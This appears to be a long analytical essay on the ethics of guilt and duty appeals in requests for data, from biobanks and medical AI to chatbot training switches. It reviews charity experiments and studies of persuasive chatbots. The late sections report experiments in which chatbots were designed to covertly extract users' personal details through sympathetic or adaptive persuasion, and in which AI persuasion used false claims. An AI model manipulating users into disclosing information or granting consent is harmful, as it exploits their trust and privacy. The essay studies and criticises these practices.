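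Harris thinks this last idea is muddled. A good salary persuades people to take jobs they would otherwise refuse, and nobody concludes that their judgement has failed. He would object to an offer only if the thing offered was itself improper, such as drugs for an addict. Guilt isn't a payment, but his distinction is useful here. A moral appeal may properly change someone's mind, but not through fear of losing a doctor's care. Schaefer and colleagues want doctors to encourage patients to join studies, but warn that patients may fear their doctor will abandon them if they refuse.

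Together, the Helsinki rules seem to require neutral invitations. Ursin and Solberg disagree, and base their alternative on the Norwegian custom of *dugnad*, in which neighbours do a large job together, such as roofing or haymaking, without pay, and each can expect the same help in turn. They think that if a study resembles a real dugnad, researchers may tell people they ought to take part. The risk and inconvenience must be negligible, the purpose must be uncontroversial, and participants must share as equals in the common good it produces.

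HUNT's invitation asked people to "give each other an hour for better public health". Ursin and Solberg think this language was roughly justified, although participants worried that commercial use could change the study's character. They think such language was not justified for MIDIA, a Norwegian study of type 1 diabetes. Its letter congratulated parents on their "newborn citizen" and invited the baby to make a "first benevolent contribution to society". The study then told some parents that their child had a higher genetic risk of a disease nobody could prevent. It asked those families for monthly stool samples for three years and for blood samples until the child was 15. Norway's Biotechnology Advisory Board concluded that the law forbade such tests on children.

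They also describe a wealthy farmer in Valdres who called a dugnad to build a mountain hotel. His neighbours worked for nothing, but the profits were private, and the hotel's owners would never help them build hotels of their own. Ursin and Solberg accept commercial research if ethics committees oversee it and it adds to publicly funded work without replacing it.

Norwegian ethics committees are reluctant to approve words like "dugnad" in recruitment material. Ursin and Solberg think neutral wording has its own drawback, because people who are told they ought to join have more reason to ask whether the research deserves their participation. That may be true of a letter read at home, but it is less likely to be true of a pop-up that blocks a user's work.

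Biobanks pose a further problem because they often rely on broad consent, a single agreement that covers many future uses not yet specified. People who give it mostly trust the institution and its overseers, since they can't judge studies that nobody has designed. The promised benefits are equally vague, so people who respond to an appeal to "science" must trust the institution about those too. Some writers use the supposed duty to take part to justify asking for even less than broad consent. *Inclusion of Residual Tissue in Biobanks* sets out the argument that if people ought to let researchers use leftover tissue, it is reasonable to include it by default and let them opt out. This moves quickly from what people ought to do to what an institution may presume they have agreed to. Harris makes that move openly, saying that when we don't know people's wishes, we may assume they want to meet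 their obligations.

### The biobank for earthquake survivors

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami killed more than 15,800 people in Japan. The worst damage was in Tohoku, a region already short of doctors. The disaster destroyed 10 of the 380 hospitals in the region's three hardest-hit prefectures and badly damaged 290. Within months, government bodies were discussing a huge biobank there, as Matsui and Tashiro (2014) recount in *Ethical challenges for the design and conduct of mega-biobanking*. In February 2012 Tohoku University set up an organisation to run it, with 15.8 billion yen in government funding, most of it from the reconstruction budget. The plan was to collect samples and health records from 150,000 people, including 80,000 disaster victims.

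The organisers offered participants free health checks, individual results and referrals to specialists, and promised to watch over their health for years. They also sent young doctors in four-month shifts to damaged areas, where they treated patients and helped recruit people for the biobank. The organisers promised the region a rebuilt health system, new industry and jobs.

Hidetoshi Mitobe, a doctor and survivor who helped organise a citizens' group, argued that the project broke the Declaration of Helsinki's warning about dependence and duress, and its rule that research on a vulnerable community must respond to that community's health needs and priorities. The government and university had designed the project without consulting the survivors, who needed clinics, medicine and homes more urgently than a genetic database. Another doctor, Hideki Komatsu, complained that reconstruction money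 would mainly benefit researchers and large businesses.

The project's defenders had a reasonable case, because Tohoku's shortage of doctors was older than the earthquake and a long-term research centre might do more about it than a few months of emergency aid. Matsui and Tashiro accept that the benefits could be enormous. But they doubt that people with little access to care could comfortably refuse a project that offered some, especially if their neighbours believed the region's recovery depended on it. The organisers used separate consent forms for the health check and the biobank. Matsui and Tashiro think this was not enough, and suggest that recruiters should be independent of both the research and the health services.

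By September 2013 more than 10,000 people had joined, and over 60% of those asked had consented. That figure can't settle the dispute, because people who wanted to help their region and people who were afraid of losing a doctor would have signed the same form. It does show that people could refuse, since more than a third of those asked may have done so.

The pressure on the survivors came from their circumstances and from who was asking, and it required no lies or insults. A committee that checked only the wording of the leaflet would have missed most of it. A government advisory committee discussed broad consent and the need to keep participation voluntary, but never considered the Declaration of Helsinki's provisions on vulnerable people.

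### Health records for medical AI

People have since extended the same arguments from blood samples to health records, which AI developers use to train programs that read scans or predict illness. *Do people have an ethical obligation to share their health information?* cites a 2013 proposal by Ruth Faden and colleagues that patients have an obligation to contribute to research that improves the care they receive. Faden also co-wrote the early account of manipulation as pressure, so she evidently saw no conflict between protecting people's choices and telling them they have an obligation.

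Müller (2022), in *Is there a civic duty to support medical AI development*, examines three arguments for such a duty. One appeals to a duty of rescue, which requires a person to save someone in an emergency if she can do so without giving up anything of similar moral importance. Müller replies that sharing a record never rescues anyone in this sense, because the sharing happens long before the emergency and a doctor or a program does the rescuing. Even if society has a duty to fund and improve emergency care, citizens might do their part by paying taxes or giving blood instead. This reply works against a strict duty of rescue, but less well against Harris, who asks only whether an act will probably prevent serious harm.

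Another argument is that sharing carries low risks and high benefits. Müller reports one estimate that Americans had about a 0.02% risk of a health-data privacy breach between 2009 and 2016, compared with a 0.7% risk of injury in traffic in 2009. He objects that such comparisons often include only the likelihood of a harm and leave out how bad it would be and who would suffer it. Removing names may not protect privacy for long. Researchers built a program that could match images from a public collection of over 110,000 unnamed chest X-rays to named X-rays elsewhere.

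The last argument is that public money pays for much of the care that generates health records, so patients can't claim exclusive rights over them. At most, this gives the public a claim to the records, so a hospital needs another reason to give them to a private developer.

Some writers conclude from the benefits of sharing data that people from under-represented groups have a special duty to share, because a program trained on few images of dark skin may miss skin cancer in dark-skinned patients. That would place the greatest moral demand on people whom medicine has often served worst. Müller prefers to speak of responsibilities that differ between groups, institutions and kinds of data. *The Ethics of Leveraging Routinely Collected Patient Data for AI Development* (2026), a review of research on the subject, adds that new models may use old records in ways that patients could not have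 foreseen when they agreed.

### Does the duty extend to a commercial chatbot?

None of these critics denies that helping is good, so a chatbot company can still invite people to share their chats for other users' benefit. But a company that tells users to "do your part" needs to show that they have a duty to share, and the public-good argument is the most promising way to do that.

A commercial chatbot is not a public good as Schaefer and colleagues define one. The company can close an account, raise the price or withdraw the model, and each answer uses computing time that someone else could have used. The company could turn what it learns from chats into a public good by publishing it, but it has commercial reasons not to. The reply about patents only weakly answers this objection, because a patent makes an invention public and then expires, whereas a company can keep a model's weights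 secret for as long as it likes.

There are exceptions. Anyone can copy and run a model that its developer has released for download. Protection against scams can also help people who have never used the chatbot, because a model that refuses to help a fraudster protects his targets. A company is therefore more justified in speaking of duty when it appeals to safety than when it promises users better models, provided that it uses the chats for safety and shares what it learns with other developers.

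The fairness argument is even weaker. Subscribers have paid for the service. Chan and Harris might say that free users are travelling on a 50p ticket, but the company chose the price. If it wants chats in return, it can say so and let users decide. That would be an agreement with the company, not a debt to other users, many of whom contributed only because they never changed the default. Chan and Harris also base the duty partly on an unmet need, and a company that already trains on millions of people's chats by default would have trouble showing that it needs one more person's. It could make a better case to speakers of a language that its model handles badly.

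Harris and Rhodes both make access to the results part of their arguments. *Solidarity and the ethics of exposing others to risk in medical research* similarly holds that the knowledge should go to those who need it, not only those who can afford it. A free chatbot partly meets this condition, but if the company keeps its best model for subscribers, free users may help to build something they can't use.

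Schaefer and colleagues also rely on independent review. They can tell patients to trust that a study is worthwhile and reasonably safe because an ethics committee has checked it. Chatbot companies don't normally ask such a committee to approve training on chats or the wording of the request to users, but they could. For the study of early risers, a public research ethics committee had approved UK Biobank's work, and 23andMe had a private review board examine its protocol. A board that the company pays is less independent, but its job is still to raise any objections to the plan.

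The risks of sharing chats vary more from person to person than the risks of joining a biobank. Sharing chats takes no time and requires no blood sample, and a user who asks only about recipes risks almost nothing. Another user may have described an affair, a client's lawsuit or the illness of a friend who never agreed to anything. HUNT could tell each person in advance that it would take some answers and a few centilitres of blood. A chatbot's training switch covers conversations the user hasn't had yet, so she can't know how much she is agreeing to give.

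## Experiments on the wording of requests for money and data

Some people say yes to a request because they want to help, and others because they find it awkward to refuse. Economists who study charity separate these motives by giving people an easy way to avoid the request. People who want to give will still wait for the collector, or even go looking for one, while those who give only because refusing is unpleasant will avoid being asked.

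### Letting people avoid the collector

*Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (DellaVigna, List and Malmendier, 2012) describes a door-to-door collection at 7,668 homes in wealthy towns around Chicago. The collectors, mostly students, asked for money for either a well-known local children's hospital or an unfamiliar hurricane research centre in another state. Some households got the usual surprise visit. Others found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, giving the hour of the visit. Some of the flyers had a "do not disturb" box to tick, and collectors didn't knock if it was ticked.

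About 41% of households opened the door to a surprise visit. The flyer reduced that share by 9%, and the flyer with a tick box reduced it by 23%. About one household in ten ticked the box. On the whole, people tried to avoid the collectors, and more did so when they only had to tick a box.

The plain flyer made little difference to how many people gave, as would be expected if it helped about as many unwilling donors to be out as willing ones to be at home. The tick box lowered the share of households that gave by about two percentage points, from 7% for the hospital and 5% for the hurricane centre. Almost all the drop was in gifts of $10 or less. Of the thousands of households that had learned about the charities from a flyer, only one gave by post or online.

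The two-point drop is less certain than it looks. It is statistically significant at the usual level only when the researchers pool the two charities. In the raw figures for the hospital, households with a tick box gave slightly more often than those with no flyer (7.9% against 6.8%), and the drop appears only after an adjustment for the collector, day and time. The adjustment is reasonable, because the researchers did not run every version on every day, but it is large enough to reverse the raw difference.

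DellaVigna and colleagues also considered other explanations. The tick box might have made the charities look less reputable, but that should have put off large donors as well as small ones. Some people might like a charity and dislike strangers at the door, but they could have posted a cheque, and almost nobody did. The lack of posted cheques is weaker evidence for small gifts, since few people would bother to post $5.

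In December 2009, Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (*Avoiding the Ask*, 2017) placed Salvation Army bell ringers at one or both main doors of a supermarket near Boston, so shoppers had to walk further to avoid them. Some of the time the ringers only rang their bells. The rest of the time they also tried to make eye contact and said, "Hi, how are you? Merry Christmas. Please give today."

When only one door had a bell ringer, the spoken request raised the number of givers by 55% and the total given by 69%. It also reduced traffic through that door by about a third, as shoppers went in and out another way. Ringers who didn't speak caused hardly any detours, although their bells and red aprons made them easy to notice.

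The researchers overlooked another entrance around the corner, so they could only infer detours from the drop in traffic at the main doors. They also had only 16 blocks of about 90 minutes each to compare. In 2013 they went back and counted shoppers at the same times of day with no collectors present. Traffic hardly varied, so unusually quiet hours are unlikely to explain the result. A later experiment at a supermarket in Anchorage, Alaska, found less avoidance, and none when the temperature fell to 0°F (−18°C).

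The spoken request gave shoppers no new reason to donate, since they already knew who the Salvation Army was and what the bell meant. DellaVigna and colleagues would say that it made refusing more unpleasant. Andreoni and colleagues prefer the explanation that a direct request stirs empathy, which leads people to give more than they had planned. They compare a shopper who takes the side door to a dieter who avoids chocolate cake. A thoroughly selfish person would not need to avoid the collector. Andreoni and colleagues still conclude that most of the shoppers who avoided the collector would have given nothing if asked, so these shoppers were mainly avoiding the discomfort of saying no.

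The two explanations predict much the same behaviour, but they differ on whether a donor who says yes wants to give. If she gives because refusing is unpleasant, she would rather not give and knows it. If the request makes her feel empathy, she wants to give at that moment, though she didn't in the car park. It is hard to say which of her two judgements is better. The same question arises when a user who would calmly turn off data sharing on a settings page agrees to it in a pop-up about people she could help.

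### The price of saying no

DellaVigna and colleagues put the discomfort of refusing into a formula. A person's utility, or overall satisfaction, from giving *g* at the door and *m* by post is

U(g, m) = u(W − g − m) + a·v(g + θm, G) − s(g)

The first term is the satisfaction she gets from the money she has left, where *W* is what she started with. The second is what she gets from giving. The number *a* measures how much she cares about the charity or enjoys donating, *G* is what other people give, and *θ* is a fraction below 1 that allows for the trouble of posting a gift. The last term is the social pressure cost, the discomfort of refusing or giving too little while the collector is watching:

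s(g) = S·(k − g) if g is less than k, and 0 otherwise

Here *k* is the smallest gift that removes the discomfort completely. The researchers set it at $10, the median donation. Someone who gives nothing feels the full discomfort, *S* times *k*, and someone who gives $5 feels half of it. Anyone who is out or doesn't open the door feels none.

To express this cost in dollars, the researchers needed to know how money affects whether people answer the door. They sent other visitors to ask people to complete a short survey, with some of the flyers announcing payments of $0, $5 or $10. They estimated that each dollar at stake changes the chance of answering by about four percentage points among people who notice the flyer, and that 34% of households notice it. If refusing the hospital costs people the equivalent of $3.75, a flyer should make those who intend to refuse about five percentage points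 less likely to answer (0.04 × 0.34 × 3.75). The researchers worked in the opposite direction, searching for the costs that best reproduce all the observed behaviour at once.

The estimated cost of refusing was $3.75 for the hospital and $1.44 for the hurricane centre, though the second figure is barely distinguishable from zero. Refusing a well-liked cause apparently costs more. According to the model, about three-quarters of the hospital's donors would have given something without any pressure, but only about half were glad of the visit, because many gave more than they wanted to. The collector's call left the average household $1.10 worse off, and the hospital gained only $0.24 per household after paying the collectors' wages.

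By the same estimates, the tick box would cut the average household's loss to $0.56 and slightly increase what the hospital kept, because generous donors would still answer the door and collectors would save time by skipping people who don't want to see them. A company that makes its request easy to avoid might likewise lose less than it fears, though a chatbot company saves no wages when a user skips a pop-up.

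The surveys are closer to a request for data, because the visitors asked for information, not money. The estimated cost of refusing one was $6.20, more than for either charity. Yet the tick box hardly changed the share of households that completed an unpaid five-minute survey (about 14% with the box and 15% on a surprise visit). Fewer people opened the door when they had the box, but those who stayed away seem to have been mostly people who would have refused. A request can therefore make many people uncomfortable while gaining few extra responses.

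These dollar figures depend on the model's assumptions. The estimated cost of refusing the hospital ranged from $2.42 to $5.00 when the researchers changed their assumptions about how generosity varies between people. The setting matters even more. Andreoni and colleagues estimated that the detour to the side door was about 70 feet and took about eight cents' worth of a shopper's time. For a shopper who found it hard to choose between the detour and walking past the collector, refusing must have cost about eight cents too. DellaVigna and colleagues expect social pressure to explain less about requests by post, and a request on a settings page is more like a letter than a visit to someone's door.

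### The model applied to a data-sharing prompt

DellaVigna and colleagues simplify their model for surveys, where people can only say yes or no, and the simpler version also suits a request to share chats. Let *b* be the value a user places on helping others by sharing, *c* the privacy she gives up, and *S* the discomfort of refusing. She shares if

b − c > −S

This means that she may share even when *b* is smaller than *c*, as long as refusing would feel worse.

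In an invented example, a company asks 100 chatbot users to share their chats. Thirty are keen, with a benefit of $3 and a privacy cost of $1 each. Twenty are wavering, with a benefit of $1 and a cost of $1.50. Fifty are reluctant, with a benefit of $0.50 and a cost of $3. The company tries the plain, shaming and exaggerated requests described earlier, and an informative one that adds a true and relevant fact, for example that shared chats recently exposed an error in the chatbot's advice on drug doses.

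Suppose that refusing costs $1 under the shaming request and nothing otherwise. The informative request makes sharing worth $1 more to everyone. The exaggerated request makes everyone believe that sharing is worth $1 more, when it isn't.

| Request | Who shares | Share of users | Net gain to the 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Keen | 30% | 30 × $2 = $60 |
| Shaming | Keen and wavering | 50% | $60 − (20 × $0.50) − (50 × $1) = $0 |
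| Exaggerated | Keen and wavering | 50% | $60 − (20 × $0.50) = $50 |
| Informative | Keen and wavering | 50% | (30 × $3) + (20 × $0.50) = $100 |

A company that counted only agreements would rate the last three requests equally. Each raises sharing from 30% to 50%, but one uses an insult, one a falsehood and one a good reason. Higher compliance alone therefore doesn't show that a request is manipulative or that it is harmless. The shaming request mostly harms the 50 users who refuse anyway, and that harm wouldn't appear in the company's records.

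A neutral button marked "Don't ask me about this" would help to distinguish the shaming request from the other two. Wavering users would press it to get away from the shaming request. They would ignore it under the informative request, because they now want to share, and under the exaggerated request, because they wrongly believe that sharing is worth it. Since the button wouldn't reveal deception, someone also has to check whether the claims are true.

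### Guilt that works and shame that annoys

An insult may work less well in practice than the example suggests. Scientific American's *Guilt-Tripping for the Public Good Often Achieves Its Intended Result* describes an experiment by the communication scientist Monique Turner, who showed people one of two advertisements for testing for sexually transmitted diseases. Both had a multiple-choice question about what or who would give a partner an infection. One offered answers about behaviour, such as "someone with forgetful behavior", and the other about character, such as "a selfish person". People who read the answers about character were more likely to feel angry and manipulated.

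A button that says "No, I only think of myself" also turns a person's choice into a judgment of her character. Turner's result suggests that many users would notice and resent this. They may still click "Share" to get rid of the pop-up, which is harder to ignore than an advertisement.

Milder guilt seems to persuade better. Another communication scientist, Wei Peng, analysed 26 studies of guilt appeals and found that they work if they don't make people feel responsible for the problem. Robin Nabi, who studies persuasion, recommends saying that "we" need to do something different, because "you" sounds like an accusation. Offering an easy action that relieves the guilt also helps. In a trial with about 400 people, adding practical advice and a hopeful line to posters about texting while driving made readers less defensive and strengthened their intention to stop.

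A data-sharing switch fits this advice fairly well. The company can describe people who need help, blame nobody, and let users relieve their guilt with one click. If these findings carry over to requests for data, the guilt appeals that collect the most data will sound warm and reasonable, and users and regulators looking for insults will miss them. But much of this research measures people's stated intentions, which they may overstate just after reading an appeal to their conscience.

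### What makes people willing to donate data

Researchers have begun to run similar trials on data donation, which means voluntarily giving personal data, without payment, for a stated common good. *Encouraging Data Donations* (Hartl and Schnurr, 2025) reports a preregistered study that tested several features of a request on a representative sample of people in the UK. People were more willing to donate when the request emphasised immediate benefits to society, and less willing when it asked for broad consent. Telling them what other people do had no significant effect.

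The result for broad consent is a problem for chatbot companies, because their training switches also cover future conversations and future models. If British adults react to chatbots as they did in this experiment, a company that stated this would get fewer agreements than one that wrote only "for everyone". The result for immediate benefits also gives companies a reason to suggest that sharing data helps right away, even though training takes time and a user who shares a chat today may never see what it changed.

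Hartl and Schnurr also found that a sense of social duty was a key motive for donating, but a generally altruistic character was not. They measured people's sense of duty and did not create it, so they can't show that saying "do your part", as the bioethicists want recruiters to do, would make people more willing to donate. That appeal might only irritate people who don't already feel a duty.

IESE Insight's *How to save a life* summarises research on medical data by Tawfiq Alashoor and three co-authors. They found that privacy concerns tended to weaken when a request evoked empathy or stated how the data would help others, even in people who cared a great deal about privacy. Mentioning privacy protections as well as the benefits also reduced reluctance, but less than trying to boost empathy alone, probably because some people hadn't been thinking about privacy until they read the reassurance.

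A company that tested both versions and kept the more successful one would therefore drop the information about privacy and end up with something like the trimmed request, even though nobody had set out to hide anything. Some of the extra donors might have reasonably judged that the benefit to patients mattered more than a small risk. Others might have overlooked a risk they would have minded. Alashoor warns organisations not to manipulate people into disregarding their privacy concerns, and calls designs that do this dark patterns. Alashoor also advises managers to explain privacy protections clearly, while acknowledging that this may reduce donations.

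Bongard-Blanchy, Sterckx and colleagues (2023), in *Analysing the Influence of Loss-Gain Framing on Data Disclosure Behaviour*, showed 848 people requests from phone apps to use their data, worded positively, negatively or neutrally. The wording made a difference only when people couldn't easily understand the request. In those cases, negative wording made people more likely to agree, and positive wording made them less likely to, possibly because it aroused suspicion.

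This experiment tested gains and losses without appealing to duty or community, so it bears only indirectly on prosocial appeals. But few users understand what training a model on their chats means. If the pattern holds for requests to use chats in training, "Help us make the assistant better" could do worse than a neutral sentence, and "Without your chats, the assistant will make more mistakes" could do better. The second sentence would also mislead a user who took it to mean that her own chats made the difference.

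### From stated willingness to real donations

Fewer experiments have given people a real decision about donating their data than have asked whether they would donate it, which commits them to nothing. One experiment with a real decision had only 24 participants and produced two papers, *Me Among Us*, by Chen and Pino (2026), and *Framing Data Choices*, by Chen, Pino and Schmidt (2026). The participants, graduate students at a design school in Chicago, looked through charts made from their own university calendars. They then chose whether to donate the anonymised data to the school, which wanted to improve its scheduling and use of rooms.

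Three groups of eight students saw different charts. Five students donated in the group that saw only their own data, seven in the group that saw their own data next to averages for other students, and three in the group that saw only combined figures for all students. The combined figures were meant to emphasise what the school could learn from everyone's data together.

The gap between 87.5% and 37.5% reflects the decisions of four people. The p-value was 0.12, meaning that chance alone would produce differences this large about one time in eight. Chen and Pino put the probability that comparison with other students produced a higher donation rate than the combined figures at about 98%, while Chen and colleagues put it above 99.9%. A standard calculation from the counts, which starts by treating all donation rates as equally likely, gives about 97.5%, so the lower figure is the believable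 one. Even that overstates the evidence, because it compares the best of three groups with the worst.

The experiment also doesn't show that appeals to a community's benefit put people off, because all three groups heard the same purpose and only the charts changed. Students who saw the combined figures often couldn't tell whose data they were looking at, and one asked, "Wait, is this mine or everyone's?" They may have refused, reasonably, because they didn't know what they would be giving away. The seven donors in the comparison group may have agreed because they understood their data better, or because seeing their classmates' averages made them want to fit in. The donation rate doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

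A larger experiment used a chatbot, although the request was a fixed text. Wildemann and Ambach (2026), in *Trust by Context, Not by Design*, invited Swiss residents to ask a chatbot about upcoming referendums and then to donate their anonymised conversations to help improve it. Some participants saw a label, based on those on food packaging, that explained where the model came from and how it protected their data. Some got a control panel for limiting how their data would be used. Some got both, and others got only a short text and a yes-or-no choice.

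Of the 205 people in the final sample, 91.7% agreed to donate. The rate was 90% with neither the label nor the panel, and between 90% and 94% in every other group. Participants believed the decision was real, so their choices are better evidence than answers to a hypothetical question. But the researchers stored none of the conversations, and told participants so at the end.

Wildemann and Ambach go too far in concluding that the label and the panel had no effect on donations, though they cite a Bayesian analysis that favours this view. When 90% of people agree anyway, the rate can rise by at most ten points, and groups of about 50 are too small to detect a change of a few points. Their estimate for the panel is compatible with anything from halving the odds of donating to quadrupling them. The label also failed to make people feel better informed, so the result for the label is weak evidence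 about whether openness matters.

The experiment also did not test the effect of the prosocial appeal, because everyone received the same one. The high rate is probably due in large part to the setting, a non-commercial academic project with a Swiss model on Swiss servers. About half of the participants were recruited through LinkedIn, university networks and personal contacts, and people may be reluctant to refuse someone they know. But this reluctance can't fully explain the rate, since 92.9% of those recruited through a commercial survey panel also agreed. The researchers excluded 79 people who didn't finish the final questionnaire, which may have raised the rate if less cooperative people were more likely to quit.

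The most useful result comes from the 102 people who had the control panel. They had to choose settings before they could answer, and most chose limits:

| Setting | Most common choice | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| What to share | Full conversations | 73.5% |
| Purpose | Academic research only | 67.6% |
| How long to keep it | Until the research is finished | 59.8% |
| Where to store it | Switzerland only | 47.1% |

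Nearly three-quarters of these people were willing to share even whole conversations about politics. Their restrictions mostly ruled out commercial use and indefinite storage. Some may have chosen limits only because the panel suggested them, but the panel also offered looser options.

In the groups without the panel, 93 of 103 people clicked yes, and a company with a single switch would have counted all 93 as willing contributors. The researchers didn't record what limits these people would have wanted. But because they assigned people to groups at random, about two-thirds of the 93 would probably have restricted their data to academic research too, if given the choice.

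## Experiments in which a chatbot does the asking

A settings page shows every user the same text and can't answer objections, whereas a chatbot can keep discussing the request. If a user says she won't share her chats because they contain a client's name, the chatbot can tell her how to leave those chats out. If she changes the subject, it can ask again in different words half an hour later. It can also choose a reason that suits her, since she may already have mentioned that her mother is ill or that she teaches chemistry, and it can sound grateful or disappointed.

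Some of what a chatbot says when it asks could help a user decide, because she can't learn from the label on a switch whether her own chats are safe to share. But conversation also makes a request harder to avoid. Shoppers who disliked the Salvation Army's bell ringer could use another door, while a user avoiding a chatbot's request may have to give up the help she came for.

It isn't clear that conversation persuades people better than fixed text. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues of research up to October 2025, reviews several experiments that compared the two. In one large experiment, talking with an AI changed people's opinions substantially more than reading a message from it. In two others, a chat did no better than a written passage. A trial that promoted greener habits found no significant change in what people said they did with either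 format. Giving data or consent is also an action, so evidence about opinions may not apply to requests for them.

### Asking for personal details

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, built twelve chatbots by combining three language models with four behaviours. The harmless chatbots only chatted. The blunt ones asked outright for personal details, the helpful ones answered the user's question before asking, and the sympathetic ones also offered emotional support and stories about other people. The researchers randomly assigned 502 people to the chatbots, let them talk about whatever they liked, and told them the study's full purpose only afterwards. Software counted the personal details in each conversation, from ages and hobbies to health problems and incomes.

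All three kinds of data-seeking chatbot collected far more data than the harmless chatbots, which collected almost none. This is the most reliable result because participants were randomly assigned to chatbots.

The researchers also tried a voluntary form with a separate group of 50 people, who saw only the form. Only 24% of them gave any details, compared with 97.5% of people who used a helpful data-seeking chatbot and 93% of those who used a sympathetic one. This gap is less informative than it looks, partly because those two chatbots had been the most successful of the nine data-seeking ones at getting people to talk. The form also appeared before any conversation had started and had a button for continuing without giving anything. It promised a more personal chat in return for the details, so it didn't appeal to anyone else's benefit.

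Another of the paper's comparisons is weaker still, because it uses different measures for the form and the chatbots. For the form, it gives the share of people who completed every field, which was 6%. For the two chatbots, it gives the average share of questions that users answered, which was 84% and 88%. Someone who answered nine questions out of ten would count as 90% on the chatbots' measure but as zero on the form's. The 6% is also just three people, all of whom gave false information.

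Even so, there is good reason to expect people to reveal more in conversation. A form shows all its questions at once, and the user makes one decision about them. In a chat, the user decides about each question separately, and each seems to follow from the last. One participant asked a sympathetic chatbot for honeymoon advice and soon told it that their mother still opposed the marriage and that the couple had met at 16.

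The sympathetic chatbots collected significantly less data than the blunt and helpful ones, but Zhan and colleagues call the sympathetic approach the most effective of the three. Its advantage was that its users lied less. The researchers checked participants' answers against the recruitment website's records and confirmed 40 cases of false details, 33 from users of the blunt and helpful chatbots, four from users of the sympathetic ones and three from users of the harmless ones. The sympathetic chatbots asked for details about as often as the blunt and helpful ones, so the difference wasn't simply due to their users facing fewer questions.

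The ratings follow the same pattern. Users thought the blunt and helpful chatbots were riskier for their privacy, and some complained of being interrogated. They trusted the sympathetic chatbots about as much as the harmless ones. No one who used a sympathetic chatbot reported discomfort, although a few found the stories fake. One told the chatbot that it didn't need the information because it was "just an AI".

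People could refuse by lying. Those who felt pressed gave a false name, or said only that they came from Europe, and so kept some control over what the chatbot collected. Users of the sympathetic chatbots rarely protected themselves like this. The questions fit the conversation better, so some users may have had good reason to answer truthfully, but they knew no more than anyone else about why they were being asked. A company that judged its requests by the number of complaints would pick the sympathetic version and might believe it had solved the problem.

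In a smaller experiment, *Power of Words* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that secretly sought private information from 84 people. Persuasive strategies roughly tripled disclosure of the details the chatbots sought. The chatbot that adapted its strategy to the user did best, with an average success rate of 73%. Users didn't notice the manipulation, and rated the manipulative chatbots as more empathetic and trustworthy. They often assumed that a chatbot needed the details to give good advice. The exact percentages are uncertain because so few people were spread over three models and three scenarios.

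None of these chatbots needed to give people a moral reason to talk. A company that runs a popular chatbot has little need to give one to collect data either, because users type in their problems anyway. But it lacks permission to use the chats for something else. Someone who tells a chatbot her salary to get advice about a pay rise hasn't agreed to let the company train on it, however willingly she answered.

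### Asking for money

Researchers have mostly studied moral appeals by having chatbots ask for charitable donations. Much of this work goes back to Persuasion for Good, a set of 1,017 online conversations that Xuewei Wang and colleagues published in 2019 to help researchers build persuasive chatbots. In each conversation, one paid human participant tried to persuade another to give part of their earnings from the task to Save the Children. About 54% of the conversations ended in a donation.

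The volunteers sometimes exaggerated. In one conversation reprinted in *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025), the persuader says that donations from "people like you" can "directly improve the lives of thousands of children". As with GitHub's claim about "your contributions", this is true only of all the donors together.

*How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (Petrova, Sokol and State, 2026) found that, among these conversations, 33% of those containing a guilt appeal led to a donation, compared with 56% of the rest. In a typical guilt appeal, the persuader said that children were dying of hunger and asked, "Don't you want to help stop that?" The paper used language models to sort the persuaders' 10,600 messages into 41 strategies. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) uses a coarser list of ten strategies that groups guilt with empathy and anger, so it can't show whether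 guilt works differently.

Guilt may have put people off, but persuaders may also have turned to it when they were already failing. The timing supports the second explanation. Only 16% of people donated when guilt first appeared late in the conversation, compared with 46% when it appeared early. The early figure is not reliably different from the 56% in conversations without guilt. The labels are uncertain, since the three language models agreed on only 16 conversations that contained guilt. Still, the donation gap was about 23 percentage points with each model's labels. Guilt clearly didn't turn many failing conversations into donations, but we can't tell from these data how many conversations failed because of it.

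*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) tested actual chatbots. In the experiment, 360 people each talked for three minutes with one of eight versions. Each version was either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. All eight asked for donations to the same fictional wildlife charity, and participants then said how much of an imaginary €10 they would give.

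Participants weren't spending real money, and the amounts they donated didn't differ reliably between the eight versions (p = 0.07). Emotional arguments raised no more than rational ones. Pessimistic chatbots raised slightly more than optimistic ones, but the difference was only borderline significant. The researchers overstate it when they write in their discussion that people donated "significantly more".

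The effect on mood was much clearer. Pessimistic chatbots left people feeling worse and less in control, and people found them less trustworthy and less competent. Genç and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that people may give to relieve a bad mood, and they propose the name "affective dark patterns" for designs that exploit this. Even without that explanation, the result resembles the doorstep collections in Chicago, because a gloomy request makes everyone who hears it a little worse off, including people who refuse, and may gain the charity very little.

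In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had 2,888 people chat by text with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, with a professional fundraiser, or about an unrelated subject. Each person could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The 18 fundraisers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity, and the researchers paid them £140 an hour. Compared with the unrelated chat, the fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave donated more.

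The researchers had told the AI to rely on concrete facts about what donations achieve. This resembles the informative request in the earlier example of the 100 chatbot users, and suggests that a company wouldn't need insults or gloom to get more people to agree. Participants still rated the AI above the fundraisers on all seven kinds of persuasion they were asked about, including stirring their emotions and making them think they would regret refusing. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people who feel convinced may give high ratings for everything.

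The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it could write. In the same paper's experiments on political opinions, its replies averaged 294 words, while elite debaters' replies averaged 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as true ones. People could hardly tell when their partner was giving them false information. If this also holds for requests for data, a chatbot could give a hesitant user dozens of reasons to share, and she probably wouldn't notice which were wrong.

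Facts about impact also support requests for donations better than requests for data. A pound given to Save the Children pays for a pound's worth of its work, but one user's chats make no measurable difference to a model. A chatbot asking for data could therefore truthfully describe only what everyone's chats achieve together.

When participants got another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the AI's conversation nor the fundraisers' still had a detectable effect on giving. This fading matters more for data sharing than for a single gift, because a user who turns on sharing after a persuasive chat leaves it on until she remembers to turn it off. The company could go on collecting her conversations for months after the argument stopped convincing her.

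### Which reason did the work?

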